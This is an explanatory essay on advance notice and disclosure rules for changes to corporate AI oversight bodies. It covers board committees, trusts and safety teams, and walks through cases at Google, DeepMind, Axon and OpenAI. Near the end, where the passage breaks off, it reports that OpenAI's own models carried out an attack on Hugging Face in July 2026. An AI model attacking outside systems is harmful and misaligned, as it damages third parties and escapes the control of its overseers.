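# Advance notice and disclosure rules for changing corporate AI oversight bodies and their mandates

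## What are AI oversight bodies, and who can change them?

An AI oversight body is a board committee, trust, advisory board, management group or team that a company charges with checking the risks or ethics of its own AI work. Most AI companies that have such bodies set them up voluntarily. Some bodies can stop the release of a model, while others can only give non-binding advice. A body's mandate consists of what it may do, what information it receives and whom it reports to. The mandate is set out in a constituting document, which may be a corporate charter, bylaws, a board resolution, a contract or a company policy, and is sometimes only an organisation chart.

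A company that creates an oversight body can usually change it. It can dissolve a committee, or keep the committee but remove its main powers, and people outside the company often have no right to be told. Advance notice and disclosure rules are meant to give them that right. Such rules are rare for AI companies. The main example is an agreement that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. How much such a rule can do depends on what kind of body it covers and who can change that body.

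### Five kinds of body

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business, the board of directors governs it, and the chief executive and other managers run it day to day. Oversight bodies sit at different points in this structure. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) takes a scheme common in banking and aviation and applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks, the second is the specialists who support, monitor and challenge them, and the third is internal audit, which reports to the board. The first two lines are part of management, so safety specialists in the second line work for the executives whose decisions they are supposed to challenge.

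A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns a particular job, and it ranks above management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews safety and can halt model releases, is a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026 and described its job as overseeing risk management at the company (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

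An outside trust is a separate legal entity with some power over the company. The best-known is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The LTBT owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Management safety groups consist of executives. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" that is separate from its board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

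External advisory boards consist of people from outside the company, usually academics or former officials. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it about a week later. The last kind, the internal safety team, is a group of employees with a standing task, such as the Preparedness team that OpenAI created in 2023 to manage severe risks from its future models.

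Large developers often have several oversight bodies. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the researchers addressed an open letter to its directors, the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A company with several such bodies could close or weaken one and still say truthfully that it has a safety committee.

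### Who has to agree to a change

The corporate charter (called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware) is the hardest constituting document to change. In the United States, an amendment normally requires votes by both the board and the shareholders, and the company must file the new text with the state, where outsiders can obtain it. A charter can also give a particular shareholder a veto. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), converting the LTBT's special share into an ordinary one under Anthropic's charter before its stock-market listing required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. But the trust is also governed by a trust agreement that is not public, so outsiders who read the charter can learn what the share does but can't tell who may change the trust's rules.

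A shareholder vote is also a weaker check if the managers hold the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, citing the company's filing for the listing, that Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive and president, are set to have 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters.

A board committee usually gets its mandate from a board resolution or from a committee charter, which the board adopts and which is separate from the corporate charter. A majority of directors can amend either document at an ordinary meeting, and the minutes normally stay private. Chief executives can rewrite many company policies alone, but Anthropic has its board approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and consults the LTBT about them. A single executive can change an organisation chart if they have authority over the staff in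 question.

| Kind of body | Usual constituting document | Who may amend it | How easy a quiet change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trust | Corporate charter and trust agreement | Board and shareholders for the charter; whoever the trust agreement names for the rest | Hard for the charter, which is on file; easier for a private trust agreement |
| Board committee | Board resolution or committee charter | A majority of directors | Fairly easy; all directors should know, but few others |
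| External advisory board | Contract or company policy | Both parties for a contract; the company alone for a policy | Easy to make, harder to hide, since outside members can talk |
| Management safety group | Company policy | The chief executive, in some companies with the board | Easy, unless the policy is public and someone compares versions |
| Internal safety team | Organisation chart | One executive | Very easy |

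The entries in the last column depend on how many people have to agree to a change and whether any of them is free to speak about it. Filing also matters, because amending a charter creates a public record even if nobody announces it, while reassigning a team may not.

### Ways to weaken a body

Dissolution is the change that outsiders are most likely to notice. A company has other options. It can:

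- dissolve the body, or let members' terms run out without appointing successors;
- narrow the mandate, for instance by turning a power to halt a release into a right to comment on it;
- replace the members, or make them easier to remove;
- cut the body's staff, budget or access to information;
- move the body to another legal entity, where it answers to different people;
- bypass it and take the decision somewhere else.

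The legal entity that an oversight body belongs to can matter a great deal. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside profit. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit above it. If OpenAI moved the committee to the PBC's board, it could keep the same members and written powers but would answer to directors who have to consider shareholders' returns.

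Access is harder to see from outside. In November 2026, a dispute at OpenAI centred on what outside assessors could see, while their title stayed the same. These were visiting assessors, not a standing oversight body. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. When the company announced the programme, with staff from four outside organisations, critics found the access much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee without pre-approval approaches assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four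 organisations, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The same problem arises inside companies. Schuett reviews the criticism that the second line in the three-lines scheme may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

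Company leaders may be able to bypass an oversight body without breaking its rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends next steps to the company's leaders, but OpenAI's framework says that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. Leaders can use that clause without amending any document, just as an executive can halve a team's staff or close off a database without amending one. A notice rule that applies only when a company amends a constituting document would therefore miss some of the most effective ways to weaken a body.

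### Three kinds of rule

An invented case shows how the possible rules differ. On 1 March the board of an AI company votes to strip its safety committee of the power to halt releases, leaving it only the right to comment. The company plans to release a new model on 10 March, and the committee has doubts about the model.

After-the-fact disclosure is a duty to report or publish a change within a set time after the company makes it. Suppose the limit is thirty days. The company removes the committee's power on 1 March, releases the model on 10 March, and publishes the change on 31 March. Journalists, investors and regulators can then ask questions and perhaps embarrass the company into reversing the change, but by then the release that the committee might have stopped is three weeks old.

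Advance notice is a duty to tell a named recipient, such as a state attorney general, before the change takes effect. The standstill period is the time between the notice and the earliest date the change may take effect. If the standstill is thirty days and the company sends notice on 1 March, the committee keeps its power until 31 March and can still block a release on 10 March. The attorney general can ask for reasons, object, or look for grounds in other law to intervene, but has no veto, so the change goes ahead if none of that works. Most of the protection comes from the standstill, because without one the company could give notice on the morning of the vote. Even with a standstill, the company can postpone the release to April. Unless the rule also requires publication, the public may never learn of the change.

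Under an approval requirement, a change takes effect only if someone other than its proposer consents, such as a regulator, a trust or the shareholders. If they refuse, the committee keeps its power. This is the strongest of the rules and the most burdensome, since it gives an outsider a say in how a company organises itself and can hold up harmless changes, or even improvements, along with bad ones.

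Whichever rule applies, someone has to decide which changes are large enough to trigger it, or "material" in legal terms. Removing the committee's power to halt a release would surely be material. Replacing one of its five members might or might not be, and companies and regulators will probably disagree about such cases.

### How common such bodies are

The best count comes from an evaluation first published in December 2025 by Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI. It covers frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. The sample was the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it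 is.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They took the criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapted them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. That paper calls for a named owner of each risk, board-level oversight of management's decisions, and independent audit. One researcher did the initial governance scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

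Stelling and colleagues count three companies with board-level risk oversight, though the third, Anthropic, is a doubtful case. It scored 25% because its board approved policy changes and received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, and the remaining nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic was the only clear case of oversight by a body outside the board, scoring 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Google DeepMind scored 10% for a vague reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other ten companies scored 0%.

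Results are similar at lower levels of the company. Only G42 described a dedicated management risk committee in any detail, and it scored 90% for this. (The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.) OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also scored 90%, in a separate category for advisory committees. No company scored above 50% for a central team that coordinates its work on AI risk.

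These scores measure what companies write down, so a firm would score zero for a strong committee that its framework never mentions and would score well for a clearly described committee that it ignores. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, and the next replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The researchers lowered the company's score, but they could not tell from the text whether the councils themselves had changed. Four of the twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, scored only 10% for describing their governance structure, and an outsider has little chance of noticing a change to a body that the company never described.

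Some of the count is already out of date. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee with two directors as members, KSL reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies joined President Trump in September 2026 in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to empower an internal team to check its safeguards, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive reports from both, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If the signatories follow through, board committees will no longer be rare among the largest developers. But the accord is not a law, so a company that sets up a committee under it can later change that committee much as it could any other.

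## Why should changing an oversight body require notice?

The argument for advance notice has four premises. People outside an AI company rely on its oversight bodies. The company has the most reason to weaken a body when that body is about to stop something the company wants to do. Outsiders usually can't see when a body has been changed. And if they hear of a change beforehand, someone may still be able to prevent it. All four premises face reasonable objections, and the last is the weakest.

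### Do outsiders rely on these bodies?

Companies invite shareholders to rely on existing oversight arrangements. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Amazon's shareholders to back a new board committee on AI and human rights. Amazon replied that its existing committees oversaw AI risks, according to Katz and McIntosh (2024) in *Corporate Governance Update*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave much the same answer to a similar proposal. Shareholders who accept that answer are relying on arrangements that the board can change after the vote.

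Published safety frameworks offer similar reassurance. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the SSC can demand reports from the company's leaders and that the board can reverse their decisions. Under Anthropic's framework, the LTBT receives the report on a model's safeguards before the company deploys it. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) cites a Brookings survey in which about 66% of people thought every company should have an AI review board. This suggests that the public likes the idea of such bodies, but it doesn't show that anyone relies on the ones that exist.

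A sceptic would say that it shouldn't, because the public loses nothing when a body that does nothing useful closes. Google wanted its short-lived external council to meet four times a year without pay, and Candelon and colleagues write that it wasn't clear which projects the council would monitor or who would act on its advice. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, conclude that most ethics boards support, complement or duplicate work that others already do.

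The sceptic's point is a good reason not to expect much from a notice rule where the oversight body is weak, though people who had been counting on the body would still learn from the notice that they should stop. The point has much less force for a committee that can halt a model release.

### When is a company tempted to weaken one?

A committee's power to halt releases hardly constrains a company as long as every release looks safe. When the committee first wants to hold back a model, the power becomes a real constraint and the company has a motive to remove it.

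The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a general version of this problem, which they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by dropping its social commitments. No small shareholder can decide the outcome alone, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who want to stay in control expect this and drop the commitments first.

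OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid that pressure by giving their boards unusual freedom from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the boards still face pressure from employees paid in shares and from the technology companies that supply money and computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, and the staff and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion, got him reinstated. The chapter suggests that this shows OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

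Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the previous version, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account concerns judgements made under a policy, but a committee with the power to halt a release would probably face the same kind of pressure.

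Companies also have good reasons to change their oversight arrangements. Karnofsky presents the 2026 revision as a repair of design flaws, and he objects to critics who treat any loosening as dishonourable. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. That seems right, and it is a strong argument against requiring approval for every change, but a weaker one against requiring notice, because outsiders can't judge a revision on its merits until they know about it.

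### What can outsiders see?

The answer depends partly on the body's legal structure, which Schuett and colleagues discuss. An external ethics board is a separate legal entity, and a contract governs its relationship with the company, so the company can't change the terms without the board knowing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, consists of a trust that Meta funds several years ahead and a company that the trust funds. The contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract.

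An internal board consists of the company's own employees, and senior management or the directors can disband it at will. Its members usually get information more easily than outsiders, but they have less protection if they argue for unpopular measures. This makes it hard for them to complain in public when the company cuts their powers.

A company that keeps its board can still replace the people on it. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a violation of the board's charter or code of conduct, and that no one should ever be removed for the substance of their decisions. They also think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. These rules limit what the company may do, but their summary of design choices doesn't include a duty to tell outsiders when the company changes the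 board itself.

Securities law gives outsiders some information, but mainly about listed companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that American listed companies discuss their AI governance every year, and notes that the requirement would not cover OpenAI and Anthropic because they are private. Anthropic would be covered once it completed its planned stock-market listing. Even then, many months could pass between a change and the next annual report, and a reader would have to compare two years' reports to notice the change.

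Leaks and public resignations are an unreliable substitute for required notice. A member of Google's 2019 council announced his resignation on Twitter in protest at how Google had set it up. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones without consulting them. In both cases, the company had already made a public announcement, and the people who objected sat on external boards. The public can't count on similar protests when an executive reassigns half of an internal safety team, and a leak may well come after the change has taken effect.

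### Can anyone stop the change?

Notice is of little use if its recipient can't or won't act on it. Investors are an obvious choice of recipient, but other shareholders can't outvote the founders at Alphabet and Meta, who control 52.9% and 60.8% of the votes respectively, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

Employees and business partners have more leverage, as the events of 2023 at OpenAI showed, but they may favour weakening oversight. Someone whose shares will rise when a model ships has a financial reason to welcome the loss of a safety committee's veto. The most awkward implication of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* for supporters of notice is that the insiders best able to stop a harmful change may be the ones who gain from it.

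A better recipient would have legal powers and no financial stake in the company. A state attorney general can meet both conditions but may be busy, short of technical staff or politically friendly to the company. So this premise holds only for some recipients, and a rule that sends the notice to the wrong one may achieve nothing.

Notice also influences the people making a change, whatever the recipient's powers, because people behave differently when they know they will have to explain themselves. After Anthropic published a report on the safeguards it had activated in May 2025, Karnofsky noticed that colleagues who were considering changing a safeguard often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have raised risk, without ruling any of them out. This is one insider's impression, and it concerns explanations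 given afterwards, but the pressure should be at least as strong when the explanation is due before the change.

Some critics think the oversight at these companies is already too strong. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They find only one earlier use of such guardians, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when it was a subsidiary of Unilever. If they are right, weakening a guardian may sometimes correct a mistake, and a rule that prevented it would do harm. A notice rule would still allow it, and if the rule also covered changes that strengthen guardians, it could warn investors before a company gave a guardian more power over their money.

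### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. A company's managers want to weaken a safety committee without telling anyone, and the change is worth B = 10 to them. If outsiders discover it, the damage to the managers is C = 30. The probability of discovery is p = 0.2. The expected cost of the quiet change is

pC = 0.2 × 30 = 6,

which is less than 10, so the change pays.

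If there is a notice rule and the managers obey it, outsiders are certain to learn of the change. The managers' expected loss rises from 6 to 30, so they drop the plan. Merging two committees that do the same work might also be worth 10 to them, but it would cause little fuss, say C = 4. Since 10 exceeds 4, the merger still goes ahead under the rule.

This works only if outsiders can tell a harmful change from a harmless one. If they treat every change as a betrayal, which is roughly Karnofsky's complaint, the managers also lose about 30 by announcing the merger, so the rule blocks it. The rule would also stop some small improvements. A harmless change worth 3 benefits the managers if they make it quietly, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, but not if they have to announce it and lose 4.

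The managers might also break the rule and keep quiet. Let S be the additional sanction for concealment if someone discovers it. Concealment stops paying only when

p(C + S) > B.

With these numbers, 0.2 × (30 + S) must exceed 10, so S must be greater than 20. The required sanction depends heavily on p, the chance of discovery. If p is 0.1, S must exceed 70. If p is above one third, no extra sanction is needed, because the expected damage already exceeds the gain. Nobody knows the real value of p for changes of this kind.

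Requiring managers to disclose the change afterwards would deter these managers just as well, provided they obeyed the rule, because they drop the plan once they know that outsiders will hear of it. Advance notice is more useful when managers would proceed even if outsiders knew. If weakening the committee is worth 40 to them, they will go ahead under either rule, and only the standstill period gives a regulator a chance to step in before the change takes effect.

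### Who has asked for such rules?

Nobody appears to have proposed a general rule that AI companies must give notice before they change an oversight body, though various people have asked for related things. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general covers only OpenAI.

Some of the proposals concern changes to safety policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks developers to ensure that changes to such a policy don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic has proposed transparency rules under which a developer's safety framework would have to address how the developer can modify it. The developer would also have to keep old versions for at least five years, which would make changes easier to trace. Neither proposal sets a notice period.

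Others want investors to know what oversight exists. In December 2025 an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, recommended that listed companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, thought investors could rely on the existing rules, as Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reports. Strauss and colleagues would go further by requiring companies to report AI incidents on the form they already use for serious cyberattacks, which is due within four days. That proposal might not cover the weakening of a committee, which is not an incident in the ordinary sense. Candelon and colleagues want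 review boards to be able to publish their recommendations and say whether the company followed them, so that a board could at least tell the public if the company had begun to ignore it.

Shareholders have mostly tried to create oversight or to write it down. In 2024, the investment firm Trillium and others asked Alphabet's board to name AI explicitly in the charter of its audit committee. In the version of the request in *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the investor network PRI, the committee would oversee AI risks to the human rights of users and others. Alphabet answered that this was unnecessary because the charter's general language on risk already covered AI. Naming AI matters for notice because the board would then have to amend the charter to take AI away from the committee, and someone could notice the amendment. Under general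 language on risk, the committee can stop discussing AI without any change to the charter.

Few shareholders have supported proposals of this kind. Glass Lewis reports that in 2026 a resolution to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI won 3.7% of the vote, and one at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001%. The founders' votes explain only part of the Alphabet result, because even if they cast all of theirs against, probably less than a tenth of the remaining votes were in favour. Average support for AI proposals of all kinds at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

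Requests for information have won more support. Across all companies, AI proposals rose from seven in 2023 to 16 in 2024, according to Board Agenda, a governance magazine. None passed, but 43.3% of Netflix's shareholders supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI and the board's role in overseeing it, and the same request got 37.5% at Apple. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board on how it organises oversight unless someone identifies a clear problem. These votes come from different companies and years, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that investors might accept a duty to disclose changes more readily than a power to veto them.

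### Would companies stop creating the bodies?

Since most oversight bodies are voluntary, a company could avoid a notice rule by never creating such a body. Lawyers already raise a similar concern with clients. Katz and McIntosh point out that naming a committee for AI makes its members individually accountable for failures, which exposes them to activist campaigns and perhaps to litigation. They suggest that boards worried about this may wish to consider it when deciding whether to assign AI oversight to particular directors or spread it widely. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would reduce their own power.

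Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence that companies' promises are affected by the fear that they won't be able to change them. He always expected Anthropic to revise its first policy, but he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had known how hard people would find it to accept revisions. A notice rule could also make companies' commitments less ambitious, since it would draw public attention to every significant revision.

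But companies may not lose much under the rule. In the illustration above, it takes away the managers' freedom to weaken the committee quietly, which is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to them. If they would abandon the whole committee to keep that 4, they can't have valued the committee very highly. They may also gain something from the rule, because investors and the public have more reason to trust a committee that the company can't weaken in secret. A committee lost in this way could still have been worth having, since it might have done useful work for years before anyone wanted to weaken it.

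A government could also require companies to have an oversight body. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A company under that law couldn't avoid a notice rule by having no committee, though it could still give the committee as small a role as the law allowed.

With or without such a law, companies are more likely to respond to a notice rule by writing vague mandates. The rule alone probably won't make them abolish their oversight bodies, because they have many reasons to keep them, including the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. But a company that must report changes to a mandate has a reason to write one with little in it to change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about a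 company's constraints is better than commitments it won't follow. On that view, a modest mandate that the company means to keep is better than a grand one that it doesn't. But a mandate that commits the company to nothing is no improvement, and a notice rule could not protect it.

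## How have companies dissolved or reorganised their oversight bodies?

The public usually hears quickly when a company closes a body made up of outsiders, but news about an internal team tends to come later, from a journalist or a departing employee, and the company may dispute it. The best-known cases include a Google advisory council that lasted nine days in 2019 and OpenAI's Preparedness team, about which OpenAI and the *Financial Times* gave conflicting accounts in August 2026.

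### Three bodies of outsiders

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to advise the company on difficult questions such as facial recognition, but Google didn't have to follow their advice. Critics objected in particular to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had opposed legal protections for transgender people, and to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James. Google scrapped the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, saying that it couldn't work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council left no work to reassign, and Google's internal reviews of its AI projects continued.

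The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health lasted longer and did more. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up the panel in 2016 to scrutinise its health business. DeepMind ran an app called Streams that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and Britain's data protection regulator later found that the trust had broken the law in doing so. The reviewers could question staff, commission their own reviews and publish their findings, but they couldn't stop a project. They published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, and in the second they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its relationship with Google.

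In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google's new health division, a change the panel had worried about. The panel would end, because DeepMind had designed it for a separate British business and didn't think it would suit a global one. DeepMind never had to declare the panel a failure or remove any of its members, since the business they reviewed had moved to another part of the corporate group. In April 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the reviewers had clashed with the company over their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google.

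Axon created its AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon accepted its recommendation not to put facial recognition on the company's police body cameras. In the spring of 2022 a majority of the members voted against even a small police trial of a drone armed with a taser. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The members had learned of the plan only shortly before the announcement and had pleaded with the company to hold back.

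Axon paused the project on 5 June, and Smith said he had meant to start a conversation. Nine members of the ethics board still resigned the next day. Axon had bypassed the board without dissolving it or changing its mandate, and the members decided their advice no longer had enough influence to justify staying. The company later set up a new advisory council.

### The OpenAI directors who lost their seats

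OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power than any of these bodies. It could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Staff and Microsoft forced his return five days later. By then, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, had agreed to leave the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

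The board kept its formal powers throughout, but it lost most of the people willing to use them. This was the change that mattered, and comparing the board's constituting documents from before and after would not have revealed it.

### Internal teams at four companies

Between 2022 and 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google all closed or split teams that worked on the ethics of their products. These teams mostly did research or advised product groups, and none was publicly known to have the power to veto a launch.

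| Team | Its job | What the company did | How the public learned | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Spotting possible harms from new products | Disbanded it in September 2022 | Press report | To other teams, according to Meta |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Studying bias in Twitter's algorithms | Laid off nearly all of it in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company | Posts by former staff | No known successor |
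| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helping designers apply the company's AI principles | Cut it heavily in 2022 and closed it in March 2023 | Press report | To product teams and the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft kept |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Making AI models safer and fairer | Broke it up in November 2023 | Press report | Mostly to the generative AI group |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Reviewing projects against Google's AI principles | Split it up in January 2024 | Press report | Mostly to the trust and safety group |

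The companies other than Twitter gave similar explanations, saying that they still cared about responsible AI and that the same people or others would do the work closer to the products. That may well have been true, but outsiders had no good way to check because the companies didn't publish what the old teams had reviewed, how often product managers had followed their advice, or whether the new arrangements worked better.

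### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI has changed its safety teams repeatedly. In December 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to a report in The Information cited in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of the company's foundation models.

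When OpenAI announced its Superalignment research team in 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The public learned a good deal about the reasons from Leike, who wrote on social media that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, OpenAI's board created a committee to evaluate the safety and security of its models, which became the SSC. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) notes that this came only weeks after the company had effectively disbanded Leike's team. The committee is made up of directors, so it is a different kind of check and can't do the work of a research team.

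Many safety staff also left OpenAI without any reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that only about 16 remained by August. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate, and OpenAI could define safety work differently. But if he was roughly right, the company lost nearly half of these staff without any decision that a notice rule could easily cover.

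The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage announced both changes himself in an essay and said that the team's members would move to other groups.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was smaller and had a vaguer job. The company created it in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. It seems too generous to call the team the successor to Superalignment, as The Next Web does, because seven people promoting a mission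 could hardly replace a research programme with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power.

During the legal battle between Musk and Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said that other teams were doing some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He listed several safety groups, including Preparedness. The figure of about 200 is far above Kokotajlo's 16, but it covers everyone from the people who build guardrails to those who write rules for how models should behave, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether work on the most severe risks grew or shrank.

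### What Preparedness did

Preparedness resembled a conventional oversight body more than the other OpenAI teams did, because its work informed release decisions. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before their public release. It also worked on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework. The team tested models and gave advice, but the company's leaders and, above them, the SSC had the power to release a model or hold it back.

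The team had lost its leader more than once before 2026. OpenAI moved Mądry to another research job in 2024. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* made the move public about a week after the company told its staff.

Another senior official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down in 2025. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that, when asked about the departure, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had already been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and made all the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

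In February 2026 OpenAI appeared to strengthen the team by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, and said the two of them would work together on changes across the company.

### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI changed the reporting lines above these teams in early July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Wired reported the changes on 10 July, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays Wired's account of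 the memo.

OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years, according to The Next Web. Critics of the second change argue that a safety team inside the research division is less independent, and less able to delay a product, than one that reports separately.

It is easy to get the order of events wrong here, because the merger became public one day before OpenAI's own models began their main attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates, mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), are these:

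- 10 July: Wired reports the merger of the safety and research reporting lines.
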